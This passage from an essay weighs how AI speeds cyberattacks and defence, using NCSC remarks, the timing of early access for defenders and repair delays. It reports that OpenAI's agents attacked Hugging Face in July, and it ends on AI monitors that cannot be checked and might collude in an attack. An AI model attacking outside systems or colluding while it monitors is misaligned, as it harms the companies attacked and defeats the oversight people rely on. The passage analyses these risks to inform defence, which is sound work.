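Defenders can run fast copies too. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Genewein and colleagues expect both attackers and defenders to use far more AI as it gets cheaper, and suggest that such contests may require the best models available.

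However, attackers can make better use of the same speed than defenders can. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attacks suit automation well because attackers get a clear signal when one works, whereas defenders often can't tell whether they have succeeded. Defenders also have to act on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the same disruption as an attack, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them and should begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence.

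Giving defenders early access can make up for some of this. Suppose a model takes a week to find all the flaws it can find in a program, and the owner needs two more weeks to repair them. If the owner gets the model two weeks before the attackers do, the owner finishes the repairs just as the attackers finish their search. If everyone gets it on the same day, the attackers have two weeks to use what they find. When both sides search equally fast, the defenders' head start has to be at least as long as the repair takes.

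OpenAI gave defenders a head start of this kind in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have the model's strongest abilities in that area. This works against human criminals, at least until another developer releases a similar model, but not against a model that is itself the attacker, because the model has its abilities before any outside defender can use them.

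Repair times vary widely. An administrator can delete a forgotten key in a minute, but replacing a cipher will take two of the best-informed companies until some time in the first half of 2027, and others may need years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. If each new model exposed new weaknesses before people had finished repairing the last ones, defenders would fall further behind. They also have to notice an attack in time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

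Defenders also need AI they can trust, and this is where superintelligence is most likely to make a difference in kind. If human-level AIs monitor other human-level AIs, people can sample the monitors' decisions and slowly work out whether they were right. That check may fail with a superintelligent monitor, because the evaluation problem applies to the monitor as much as to the system it watches. People would then have to choose between a weaker monitor that they could check but that might miss an attack, and a stronger one that they could not check and that might be part of the attack.
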